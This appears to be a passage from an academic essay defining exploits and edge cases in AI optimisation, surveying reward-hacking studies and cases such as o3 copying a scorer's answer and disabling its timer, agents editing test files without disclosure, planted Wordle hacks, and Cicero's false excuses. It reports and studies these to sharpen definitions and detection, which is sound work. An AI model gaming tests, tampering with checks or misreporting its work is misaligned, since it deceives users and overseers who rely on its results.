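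One remedy is to replace the designers' forecast with that of a panel of experts. The definition then no longer depends on what one person happens to have read, but somebody has to choose the panel, and its members may foresee things that the people running the system do not. Another response is to keep the designers' forecast as the standard, because a team that doesn't foresee an outcome has no plan for dealing with it. This fits the definition that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, where loss of control means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They add that someone who can't predict a system's actions can't reliably control them. The drive to the airport suggests a narrower claim, that unpredictable actions threaten control when their important results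 are unpredictable too.

A designer's ignorance can also bring the corrected measure to zero. This happens when a designer admits to having no idea what will happen and gives every outcome on a list the same probability. A designer who is ignorant but confident has many edge cases by the same measure. Without the correction, the first designer's surprise is equal for every outcome, and high if the list is long, so the measure doesn't help to find exploits with or without the correction.

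### Exploits planted on purpose

Some researchers deliberately put exploits into an environment and count how often models use them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games, such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, along with a small simulated file system. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution. In others, the game had a bug that the models could discover by reading its source code. Wordle, for example, accepted words that were too short and filled in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions and another let the model insert text into what the opponent read.

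For each of these hacks, Roth and colleagues wrote a function that outputs 1 if the model's action uses the hack and 0 otherwise. They call all of these exploits reward hacking, even though they had listed every one they would count before the first run. Across 12 models and 21 games, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. For the bugs alone, the average was 34.8%. If a designer had forecast that rate, each case would carry 1.5 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

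Other evaluations also test for exploits that their designers anticipated. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, each with its own opportunity to cheat. In one, a model has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and a loose automatic check will accept an invented answer. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They also hypothesised that training models to reason through reinforcement learning would make them exploit such flaws more often, and in four pairs of open models the rate rose by 32% to 170%. If exploits had to surprise the designers, the behaviour measured here would not count as exploitation.

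An obvious reply is that "unanticipated" was always a loose way of saying "unintended". Two published definitions support this, since neither depends on what anyone predicted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define a hack as an action that scores highly and that the model's developers or users did not intend. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of coding agents, looks for actions that pass a benchmark's checks without completing the task as intended. Its panel of three language models read each agent's full record and voted, agreeing with human judges 87.8% of the time.

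Here, "unintended" must mean contrary to what someone would want if they had really set the task, because the experimenters put the hidden file there to see whether models would open it, and the user who wants an honest game of Wordle is hypothetical.

The prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) make the question harder. One prompt forbids hacks. Another asks the model to reward hack at every opportunity to help test the training environments, and describes doing so as helpful and aligned. A model that follows the second prompt is doing what its instructions intend, but its behaviour is still called reward hacking. Perhaps the term now names a type of action, such as tampering with a test, whoever asks for it. Or perhaps the relevant intention is the one behind the original coding task. On either reading, the term applies whether or not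 the behaviour surprises the designers.

The word "unintended" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody had any intention about the outcome, or that somebody intended it not to happen. Roth and colleagues deliberately left their Wordle prompt unclear about whether the model may read other files, because real instructions never list everything that is permitted or forbidden. A real user who typed that prompt might have had no view about the files. Reading them would then be unintended only in the first sense, which also applies to every good idea the user didn't think of.

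"Unintended" singles out exploits only if it means that the user would have objected. If the user never thought of the option, they have not yet made that judgement, and finding out what it would be means describing the option to them, with the relevant facts, and asking. The facts can change the answer. For example, editing a saved chess game is cheating in a tournament but routine for a programmer who wants to see how an engine plays from a lost position. So under this reply the planted exploits still count as edge cases, but the surprise definition becomes very close to reflective disapproval.

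A model's intention helps to explain its behaviour, but none of the three definitions depends on it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by mistake, but they point to reasoning traces in which models acknowledge the rules and then work towards the hack anyway. They also point to the finding that a model which has hacked once in a series of games almost always does so again.

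A defender of the surprise definition could still argue that planted exploits are only stand-ins and that real reward hacking is unplanned. A review by Uuk and colleagues gives this some support. It covered studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence on reward hacking came from artificial settings, and that its emergence in natural ones was unconfirmed. The leak in *CausalGame* is a more recent case that nobody planned. But whether an exploit was planned is a fact about the designers. Suppose one team accidentally leaves a file of answers in its environment, and another team copies the environment exactly, file included, as a test. The same model receives the same inputs in both and will open the file equally often, yet only the first team has an edge case under the surprise definition. The definition is useful for judging how well prepared each team is, but it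 separates two cases in which the model behaved the same way.

### Stronger optimisers and welcome surprises

Suppose the designers consider n options, the optimiser searches m options that include those n, and each of the m is equally likely to have the highest U. The chance that the best option is one the designers never considered is then

1 − n/m

If the designers consider 20 of the 100 options the optimiser searches, the chance is 80%. If it searches 10,000, the chance is 99.8%. Real designers think of promising options first, which lowers these figures, but the chance still rises as the search widens. The formula does not include V, so it applies to cures and inventions as well as to exploits.

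Some evidence suggests that stronger systems find more exploits. *AI Finds A Way* describes a game-playing agent that found a loophole earlier algorithms had missed in the same environment. In *CausalGame*, stronger models generally repeated the leaked name more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws more often when given more reasoning effort, though it varied between settings. But a model that can find an exploit may not use it. In tests by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a hack rate of 8.5%, compared with 23.3% for the older GPT-5-Codex, though the two won almost equally often in games where they did not hack.

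*AI Finds A Way* is the largest recent collection of such surprises, and its editors used surprise as the criterion for choosing cases. They publicly asked for stories in which an AI acted in a way that surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe, and gave a sample anecdote to show how surprising a story should be. They mostly left out demonstrations staged to see whether a system would misbehave, so most planted exploits would not have qualified. The collection has 26 anecdotes, 16 new and 10 from published sources. The table sorts them by whether the people involved welcomed what the system did.

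| Group | Anecdotes | Welcome | Exploit | Mixed or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman play | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward hacking | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Foundation models | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Science | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 6 | 17 | 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The humanoid that slid on its hips, for example, is in the reward hacking group, but its designers were looking for unusual ways to move. One of the mixed cases is a controller for a fusion reactor. It amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable, but it used magnetic coils in a way that strained the machine, and the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again.

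The collection shows that surprise does not separate exploits from discoveries. All 26 cases met the same test, and they include strategies that professional Go and poker players have since adopted. The editors conclude that the aim should be to make surprises beneficial rather than to eliminate them. The 17 exploits do not show that most surprises are bad, because the call was especially for unsafe behaviour. The collection also cannot show that most exploits are surprising, since the editors left out the ones everybody expected.

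## The third definition: outcomes people would reject on reflection

The reflective definition counts a high-scoring outcome as an exploit if specified people would reject it once they knew the relevant facts and had time to consider them. Their decision to accept or reject the outcome is the reflective verdict. This definition depends on what people want, unlike the one based on surprise. If professional Go players study a move that none of them expected and choose to adopt it, the move is not an exploit. A chatbot's padding is an exploit if its readers would object once they noticed it, even if the padding is common or predictable.

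The verdict is hypothetical, so an outcome can be an exploit before anyone has looked at it. Alignment researchers have proposed a similar design, called an approval-directed agent, which takes the action it predicts a person would rate most highly after considering it at length. But "at length" and "relevant facts" are vague. To get a definite verdict, designers have to specify whose verdict it is, what those people know, how long they think, and whether they are judging the system's actions or the results.

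### Whose verdict it is

In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, drivers already on the highway might be happy with a system that blocks the on-ramps, but the people stuck on the ramps would not be. The people who designed the objective may never meet anyone waiting on a ramp, even though they are the obvious choice to judge the outcome.

A group of judges also needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose ten people review a good outcome, and each has an independent 5% chance of rejecting it by mistake. If one objection is enough to reject the outcome, the group rejects it 40% of the time. If rejection takes six votes, this happens about three times in a million. But a majority rule also overrules a single judge who has noticed a problem that the other nine missed.

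### What they know

The judges have to know how the system got its score as well as what the score was, because a single fact can reverse their verdict. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program gave the right answers almost instantly, and a customer who knew only that would have been pleased. But the program had found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It had also disabled the mechanism that the scoring system needed to measure its running time.

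Supplying a missing fact is straightforward when it corrects a mistake. A comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone about to drink a glass of bleach without knowing what it is. A good model of this person would predict that they will drink it. If we correct the person's belief about the glass in the model, it predicts that they will want water instead.

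Designers could try to avoid choosing which facts the judges know by imagining judges who know all of them. Philosophers have studied this option for decades. Ideal-observer theories, such as Roderick Firth's, explain what is right in terms of the reactions of an observer who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Ideal-adviser theories hold that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them.

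Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as between a life in the arts and one in business, where each option would turn the chooser into someone with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, describes two objections Rosati makes to ideal advisers. One is that the adviser may care about things the person does not. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how much a blunt person's remarks hurt their friends. If the blunt person has no empathy, they may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover wants it.

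Rosati's other objection is that an ideal adviser may be impossible. To appreciate fully both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown this. Norlin also points out that both objections apply only to theories that require knowledge of everything, and that a theory based on what a person is capable of knowing might avoid them.

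For most exploits, the more modest standard is enough. Someone can judge o3's program after reading a paragraph about how it works, without comparing whole lives. Rosati's problem returns when the outcome changes the judges. Suppose a content recommender slowly alters what its users enjoy. After two years they may approve of it, knowing fully what it did, although they would have rejected it at the start. Both verdicts are informed, and the later one rests on more experience. In another comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a commenter objects to giving priority to experience. The commenter expects that, as a heroin addict, they would think heroin a great idea, but does not want that future enthusiasm to count as a reason for supplying it. Designers who agree would have to use the judgments people would have made before the system affected them.

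### How long they think

A few hours of thought is close enough to ordinary life that people can roughly predict where it will lead, but it may be too short to judge a complicated outcome. A thousand years would be long enough to judge any outcome, but someone who thought for that long might end up with priorities that their present self would find alien. Their conclusions might also depend on the order in which they met the arguments.

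It is hard to say how much reflection is correct. People can judge a method of forecasting rain by whether it rains, but if an outcome is an exploit because people would reject it on reflection, there is no separate fact to check the method of reflection against. Asking which method people would choose on reflection doesn't help, because they would need a method of reflection to make that choice. People would also approve of many different methods after using them, since they usually think well of a process that gave them a new outlook.

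A more practical response is to check whether all the reasonable methods give the same verdict, rather than look for the one correct method. High-scoring outcomes then fall into three groups: those people would reject under every reasonable method, those they would accept under every one, and those on which the methods disagree. Many exploits clearly belong in the first group. Someone who paid for a fast program will reject one that works only inside the test, whether they think about it for ten minutes or a month. The recommender that changes its users belongs in the third, and designers who want a yes or no about it have to choose whose judgement to follow.

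### Acts and results

People can also approve of each action a system takes and still reject the result. The insulin controller that Laidlaw and colleagues studied gave doses that looked normal individually but left patients with dangerous glucose levels. A doctor who reviewed the doses one at a time might have approved all of them.

Conversely, an amateur chess player who has to approve each move of a strong program may veto the sacrifice that would have won the game. Judging a system by its actions therefore limits it to what its judges can understand, which makes it safer but less useful. Judging it by its results removes that limit but requires someone to predict the results or wait for them.

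### The circularity objection

Even a fully specified verdict may seem useless for building anything. The objection has four steps:

1. Designers can apply the reflective definition only if they can obtain the verdict on any outcome that the optimiser might choose.
2. If they can obtain it, they can make the verdict itself the objective.
3. An optimiser with that objective has no reason to choose an outcome that people would reject, because such an outcome scores badly.
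4. Designers who can apply the definition therefore don't need it, and designers who need it cannot apply it.

"High U, low V" was no help as a description of exploits for a similar reason. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* makes a related point about chess. Defining a good move as one that is wise, well informed and never later revealed to be bad is correct, but no program can use that definition. A computer could in principle apply a definition based on reaching a position that a fixed rule counts as a win, by searching every continuation. The search would take far too long, but the programmer would at least know what to approximate.

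The reflective verdict falls between the two chess definitions. Nobody can write it down as a rule, but people can give it, or something close to it, when asked about a particular outcome. This weakens the first step of the objection, because designers may be able to obtain a few verdicts when they cannot obtain millions. Suppose a verdict takes an hour and the optimiser compares a million options. Using the verdict as the objective would take a million hours, or about 500 working years. Reviewing only the option with the highest U takes one hour, plus another for each replacement after a rejection. If each candidate has an independent 10% chance of being acceptable, finding an acceptable one takes ten hours on average.

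That estimate may be optimistic. As Arbital's happiness example showed, the option that replaces a rejected one tends to resemble it, so people are more likely to reject the replacement too. Designers can also train a model to judge outcomes, using the verdicts they have collected, though an optimiser may then find the model's mistakes.

### Whether a veto is easier than a ranking

The second step of the objection assumes that a verdict can serve as an objective. A defender of the reflective definition can reply that the verdict is only a veto, which separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones but does not rank the acceptable ones. An optimiser with nothing else to go on would have no reason to prefer an excellent outcome to a barely tolerable one. For example, the manager of a delivery firm that wants short routes can reject a route that requires drivers to speed or skip their breaks,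 but could not rank 10,000 lawful routes by hand. Ranking them by total mileage is easy. The firm needs both the mileage and the veto, so the idea of a high-scoring route that its manager would reject is still useful.

This reply depends on a veto being easier to specify than a ranking. In one sense it clearly is. A veto over n outcomes takes at most n bits, one for each outcome, while a complete ranking takes log₂(n!) bits. For 1,000 outcomes, the veto takes at most 1,000 bits and the ranking about 8,500. People who reason differently are also more likely to agree on a veto. Two thoughtful planners may disagree about the best transport policy for a city, but both would reject one that leaves cars on the ramps for ever.

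But a veto can involve an implicit ranking, because people accept or reject an outcome by comparing it with something else. A patient might accept an unpleasant treatment if the alternative is no treatment, but reject it if a gentler one exists. The judges therefore need to know the alternative before they can give a verdict.

A veto also leaves out how bad a rejected outcome is. A system may estimate that one plan has a 1% chance of making a parcel late and another has a 1% chance of bringing down a bridge. If people would reject both outcomes, a veto gives both plans the same 1% chance of rejection. To treat them differently, the system needs a measure of severity, which is part of V.

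The reply is weakest where outcomes get worse gradually. Suppose a reward model always scores longer responses higher, and readers would accept 300 words but reject 600. The optimiser will choose the longest response readers would accept, which is somewhere between the two, so the cutoff determines the length of every response. To set the cutoff correctly, the designers have to know how readers trade length against usefulness, which they hoped to avoid specifying.

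So a veto is much easier to specify than a ranking when an exploit differs in kind from honest work. Copying the scoring system's answer differs from calculating it in this way, and telling the two apart doesn't take fine judgement. Padding differs from a good answer only in degree, so most of the circularity objection still applies to it.

### How METR's reviewers reach a verdict

METR had to give verdicts of this kind on o3's work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, its staff manually inspected runs with anomalously high scores. They found exploits in three families of tasks, then read every o3 run in those families. This turned up many more attempts to cheat, because many had failed and so had not produced a high score. On HCAST, a larger set of tasks, many scores could only be 0 or 1, so an honest success and a successful cheat got the same score. METR had another model, Claude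 3.7 Sonnet, read the HCAST records and flag suspicious ones.

Both filters had a high rate of false alarms, so a person made the final decision on each flagged run. Each filter also missed exploits that the other caught. When METR tried them on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both filters caught the same two exploits. The model-based filter alone caught two more, and the search for high scores alone caught one more.

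The first filter resembles the rarity definition because it selects scores that are unusual among a body of runs. METR used rarity to flag runs for a closer look, and human judgement to decide whether the model had cheated. Some models described their cheating openly, but in other cases a reviewer had to know the task well and read the code carefully to tell a clever optimisation from a cheat.

Two of the cases that METR found ambiguous are ambiguous for different reasons. In a task based on coding contests, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether the behavior is cheating. That depends on whether the judges consider the attempt or its result. Someone who trusted the system with real answers would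 probably object to the attempt, but it gained nothing. An exploit must score high, so a failed attempt like this is not an exploit under any of the three definitions, though it is a good reason to expect one.

In the other case, the instructions allowed only a small subset of the operations in a programming library. Models often used forbidden operations, and the scoring code frequently failed to detect this and gave their solutions very high scores. METR left the task out of one of its counts because it could not tell whether the models were breaking the rule as a learned strategy or had forgotten it. But none of the three definitions depends on a model's motive, and the people who set the task would probably reject a solution that breaks the rule.

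### Agreement between judges

If each case has a definite verdict, different judges should reach the same one. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on three kinds of prediction task, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but did not help on a hidden one. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each of 1,258 submissions was reward hacking.

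In the entity-overlap task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can therefore look up an entity's past average instead of predicting from its features. In the near-duplicate task, each public test item has near copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. In the no-signal task, the answers are coin flips, so legitimate methods can beat 50% only by luck. To do so reliably, an agent must fit its solution to the public answers.

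Raw agreement can be misleading, because two judges who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

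| Task | Called hacking by Claude | Called hacking by GPT | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 81.1% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 0.887 |
| Near duplicates | 71.7% | 73.3% | 97.6% | 0.941 |
| No signal | 11.7% | 21.0% | 86.4% | 0.521 |

In the no-signal task, the judges agreed 86.4% of the time, but chance alone would produce agreement of about 72%, so they achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to the judges applying different thresholds for noise. An agent that tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best public score will usually end up somewhat above 50%, and the judges had to decide how far above was too far. In all 41 no-signal cases that both judges called hacking, the evidence came from the record of what the agent had tried rather than from its final code. As with vetoes, the judges agreed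 when the shortcut was a distinct kind of method and disagreed more often when it was a matter of degree.

The judges' high agreement does not show that they were right, because two models can make the same mistake. Prasad and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 31 runs and removed the unclear cases, which left 25. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of them. The judges agreed with each other in 23, but in 5 of those 23 the human disagreed with both. Prasad and colleagues had deliberately included many hard runs, so these figures cannot be used to estimate the judges' overall accuracy.

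The judges' instructions also settled much of what people would otherwise have to decide on reflection. They listed the planted shortcuts and defined hacking partly by a gap between the public and hidden scores, which the judges could see. A person who had not read those instructions might take a different view of the entity-overlap task. A program that looks up each customer's past average would please a shop that wants to predict how much its existing customers will spend, but it would be useless for predicting what new customers will do. The agents' basic instructions were to get the best score, and they didn't specify which kind of customer the program was for. The two judges agreed on 96.7% of these runs because their own instructions had already settled that question.

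### Counting acts or outcomes

The choice between judging acts and judging results can change the number of exploits counted in a study. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems whose automatic checkers were faulty. Some checkers, for example, accepted only one particular answer when any valid answer should have passed. Depending on the run, the models had a tool for reporting such faults to a person, a written policy against reward hacking, both, or neither.

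Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the model hardcoded an answer or changed the test files, even if its solution was correct. Across the four conditions, the models changed test files in 95 runs, and the solution was correct in 70 of them. Someone who judges by results could argue that in these 70 runs the model had solved the problem and merely stopped a broken checker from rejecting the solution. The table shows how the totals change without these 70 runs.

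| Condition (360 runs each) | All hardcoding and test edits | Without edits that came with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 55 (15.3%) |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 38 (10.6%) |
| Written policy | 35 (9.7%) | 17 (4.7%) |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 13 (3.6%) |
| All conditions | 193 (13.4%) | 123 (8.5%) |

Excusing correct solutions hardly changes the main finding. The policy and the reporting tool together reduce hacking by 78% if acts count and by 76% if correct solutions are excused. Other results change more. Adding the reporting tool to the policy removes 46% of the remaining cases if acts count, but only 24% if correct solutions are excused. Gemini 3.5 Flash's total falls by half, from 46 to 23, when correct solutions are excused.

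Gomez gives three reasons for counting acts: researchers can fix the rule in advance without deciding which solutions are correct, the rule matches the written policy, and an earlier benchmark resolved a similar case the same way. The first reason is weaker here than it might be elsewhere, because two models independently worked out rules for checking the solutions and had no genuine disagreement about them across 424 disputed runs. The second reason applies only to runs in which the model had the policy.

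A better reason to object to the edits is that the submitted answer disclosed them in only 3 of the 95 runs, and in 2 of the 70 with a correct solution. Without disclosure, anyone who later relied on the test file would not know that it had changed. Many users would welcome a repair to a faulty checker if the answer disclosed it. People can therefore judge the same edit and solution differently depending on what the answer disclosed, which neither method of counting records.

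### Whether the system knows the verdict

Some writers on reward hacking argue that a model cannot detect that people dislike a solution if training rewards it. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, and a copied answer earns the same reward as an honest one. If anything, the reward indicates that people like the copied answer. On this view, a model can learn which solutions people would reject on reflection only if designers find a way to give it that information.

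The argument is right about older systems. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon had no information about races or what people use them for. But o3 had learned from a huge amount of human writing before anyone rewarded it for solving tasks. After o3 planned to copy the scoring system's answer, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

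Those ten answers all concern one plan, so they show that o3's judgement of that plan was stable, but not that o3 recognises every exploit. On some other tasks, it reliably maintained that its exploits were what the user intended. Asking about a plan may also prompt a judgement that played no part in making it. METR addressed this second doubt by adding an instruction to the prompt for another task, telling o3 either to solve it in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. None of these instructions made much difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the task in most of its 20 attempts under each one. If ignorance of the user's intent had been the cause, the instructions should have removed it.

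The agents that Prasad and colleagues tested also often recognised that they were taking a shortcut. Both judges called 681 of their runs reward hacking. In 113 of these, the agent's own notes questioned whether the method was valid. In another 291, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a success, so an agent can recognise a shortcut without expecting people to object to it. Adding a warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate of hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Among agents that used the shortcut both with and without the warning, however, the warning raised the share that questioned the shortcut's validity from 9.7% to 26.5%.

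The argument still holds for the reward. If copied and honest answers get the same score, the model has no incentive to avoid copying, even when it can correctly predict that people would reject it. For exploits as blatant as o3's, designers may not need to teach the model what people would reject, but they do need to make that rejection affect the score.

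## Cases on which the definitions disagree

A high-scoring outcome can be rare or common in the base distribution, anticipated or unanticipated by the designers, and accepted or rejected by people on reflection. The three definitions agree on two of the eight combinations. An outcome that is rare, unanticipated and rejected is an exploit under every definition, and one that is common, anticipated and accepted is an exploit under none. In each of the other six, one definition gives a different result from the other two.

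| Frequency | Designers' forecast | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Unforeseen | Move 37 in Go | A racing boat that goes in circles |
| Rare | Anticipated | A new way to multiply matrices | A program that quits before its tests run |
| Common | Unforeseen | Tit-for-tat | A false excuse in a negotiation |
| Common | Anticipated | Finishing a boat race | Padding and flattery |

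Every row has both an accepted outcome and a rejected one, so knowing whether an outcome is rare and whether the designers anticipated it is not enough to tell whether people would accept it.

Here, a definition misfires if it counts as an exploit something the designers would want to keep, or leaves out something they would want to stop. This test favours the reflective definition, because what designers would want to keep is close to what they would approve of on reflection. Designers need the definition to stop exploits, and a label that fits both a brilliant Go move and a circling boat doesn't help them do that. Someone who uses "edge case" just to mean "unusual case" could still reasonably reject this test. The reflective definition can also misfire, if the wrong people judge the outcome or if they have too little time or information.

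### Rare and unforeseen

In the racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and so used the game to measure how well their systems could race. The agent they trained instead circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent's average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

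All three definitions count the boat's circling as an edge case. Nearly all human players try to finish the course, the designers expected the agent to do the same, and nobody who wanted a racing agent would accept this one. This agreement makes the boat a popular example of an exploit, but also a poor test of how to define one. The remedies OpenAI suggested rely on different definitions. One was to imitate human players, which would work because they rarely circle, and another was to have people rate the agent's behaviour, which would work because they dislike circling.

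The three definitions disagree about Move 37. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn from a young age to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo did it on the fifth. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher who was there, recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that shocked players wondered whether the person placing the stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, a colleague explaining the game to the others paused and spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about 100 moves later the stone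 was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance. According to a Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human player was to choose it. AlphaGo had learned to make such estimates from thousands of expert games. After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone placing a stone at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of choosing that point. The estimate for human players was about 30 times lower, which fits the fact that they had been taught to avoid the move. Anyone who predicted AlphaGo's play from human play would have had 13.3 bits of surprise at the move.

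The rarity and surprise definitions therefore both wrongly classify Move 37 as an exploit. The rarity definition also misclassifies Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him beat AlphaGo. Google DeepMind puts the probability of that move at 1 in 10,000 as well.

A defender of the rarity definition could describe the outcome more broadly. "Winning by legal moves" is common, so Move 37 would no longer be rare. But "getting a high score in CoastRunners" is common too, so under that description the circling boat would no longer count as an edge case. Alternatively, the defender could update p. Professionals studied AlphaGo's moves and adopted some of its ideas, so such a move might no longer be rare under a base distribution drawn from today's games. But this update can happen only after people have reflected on the move and judged it good, and until then the rarity definition gives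 the wrong answer.

The surprise definition can be repaired in a similar way. As with the chess program, DeepMind's researchers could forecast that AlphaGo would choose legal moves that improved its chance of winning, and Move 37 did. The repair works here because the rules of Go define a win completely, and a win is all anyone wanted from AlphaGo in that match. But researchers could also correctly forecast that the boat would do whatever raised its score.

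The reflective definition classifies Move 37 correctly, but only if the judges have enough time. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, and a panel that had to vote within a minute might have rejected it. Quick judges can also approve something they should reject. In a 2017 experiment that *AI Finds A Way* retells, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked closer to success. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters would have rejected this from another angle, and the researchers had to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Neither case requires a change to the reflective definition, which already calls for information and time, but a designer who uses quick ratings in place of a reflective verdict will make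 both kinds of mistake.

Whether a case is rare can depend on whose behavior p describes, and whether people accept it can change over time. Libratus, a program that beat top poker players in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100. Its lead developer, Noam Brown, says that a human player would usually bet between $25 and $100. Libratus's bets were rare if p described experts, but less so if it described everyone who plays poker, because many weak players bet everything they had for no good reason. Experts had avoided huge bets because they associated them with bad play, but have since adopted them.

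Diplodocus plays a version of the board game Diplomacy without any talking. One expert, Markus Zijlstra, copied its habit of abandoning home territory to seize areas that are easier to defend, but does not copy its full opening as Germany, which builds a navy and leaves the western border weak. Zijlstra suspects the opening would improve an experienced player's average result but hates the idea of throwing away a game that might otherwise have gone well. Whether the opening counts as accepted depends on whether the judge cares more about the average result or about avoiding disasters.

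### Rare and anticipated

Researchers sometimes expect an exploit because they have told the model about it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a language model on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could still pass by having its program call a standard exit command before any test ran. Programmers hardly ever submit such a program, and a customer who had paid for a working one would reject it. But the prompt included hints about the available hacks, so the researchers can't have been surprised when the model used them.

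Only the surprise definition fails to count this as an exploit. Its defender can replace "unanticipated" with "unintended", but as the planted exploits in Wordle showed, that makes the definition nearly the same as reflective disapproval. Replacing the designers' forecast with an expert panel's can make the definition miss even more exploits. *AI Finds A Way* describes a developer named Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before. The agent stayed in the first town instead of exploring, because the animated water and flowers there kept producing new screens. Whidden worked this out only after studying where the agent had got stuck. But researchers had known for years about the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty becomes fixed on a source of random change. A panel of them might well have predicted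 the agent's behaviour, which would then not have counted as an exploit.

In the accepted half of this combination, the designers are searching for something that nobody has done before. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, looks for more efficient algorithms, and Hassabis reports that it found a new way to multiply matrices. If p describes existing programs, a new method has a probability close to zero, so the agent's main achievement is an exploit under the rarity definition. A defender of the definition could exempt novelty that the designers asked for. However, the designers of a coding agent ask for faster code, and both a new algorithm and a trick that falsifies the timing could look like novel answers to that request.

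AlphaEvolve's method counts as anticipated only if it is enough to have forecast that the system would find some faster method. The designers could not have listed the method itself in advance, because then they would already have had it. So a surprise definition applied to the exact algorithm would give the wrong result here too.

### Common and unforeseen

A well-known outcome can still be unexpected from a particular system. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Researchers had found that agents trained independently always defected. They then tried LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its actions will change what its opponent learns. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the researchers were surprised when the LOLA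 agents arrived at tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and defects only after the other player has done so.

Game theorists have known tit-for-tat for decades and regard it as a good strategy, so the surprise definition is wrong to count it as an edge case. A better-informed forecaster wouldn't necessarily avoid this mistake, because the researchers presumably knew the strategy well and didn't expect these agents to find it. A defender of the definition could count only unwelcome surprises, but someone would then have to say which surprises are unwelcome. The rarity definition gives the right answer if p describes strategies that people know and use. If p describes the earlier agents, which always defected, cooperation is rare and the rarity definition makes the same mistake.

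The rejected counterpart comes from Cicero, a Meta program that plays the full version of Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. Its developers made its messages match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it would do. A filter also removed any message that would harm its position. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, every honest message about its intentions would have done so, so the filter removed them all and Cicero said nothing. In the next round it would often apologise and say it hadn't seen the ally's message in time, and allies frequently forgave it, at least the first time. Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, presumes that it learned this excuse from human players, who often say the same thing after a silence.

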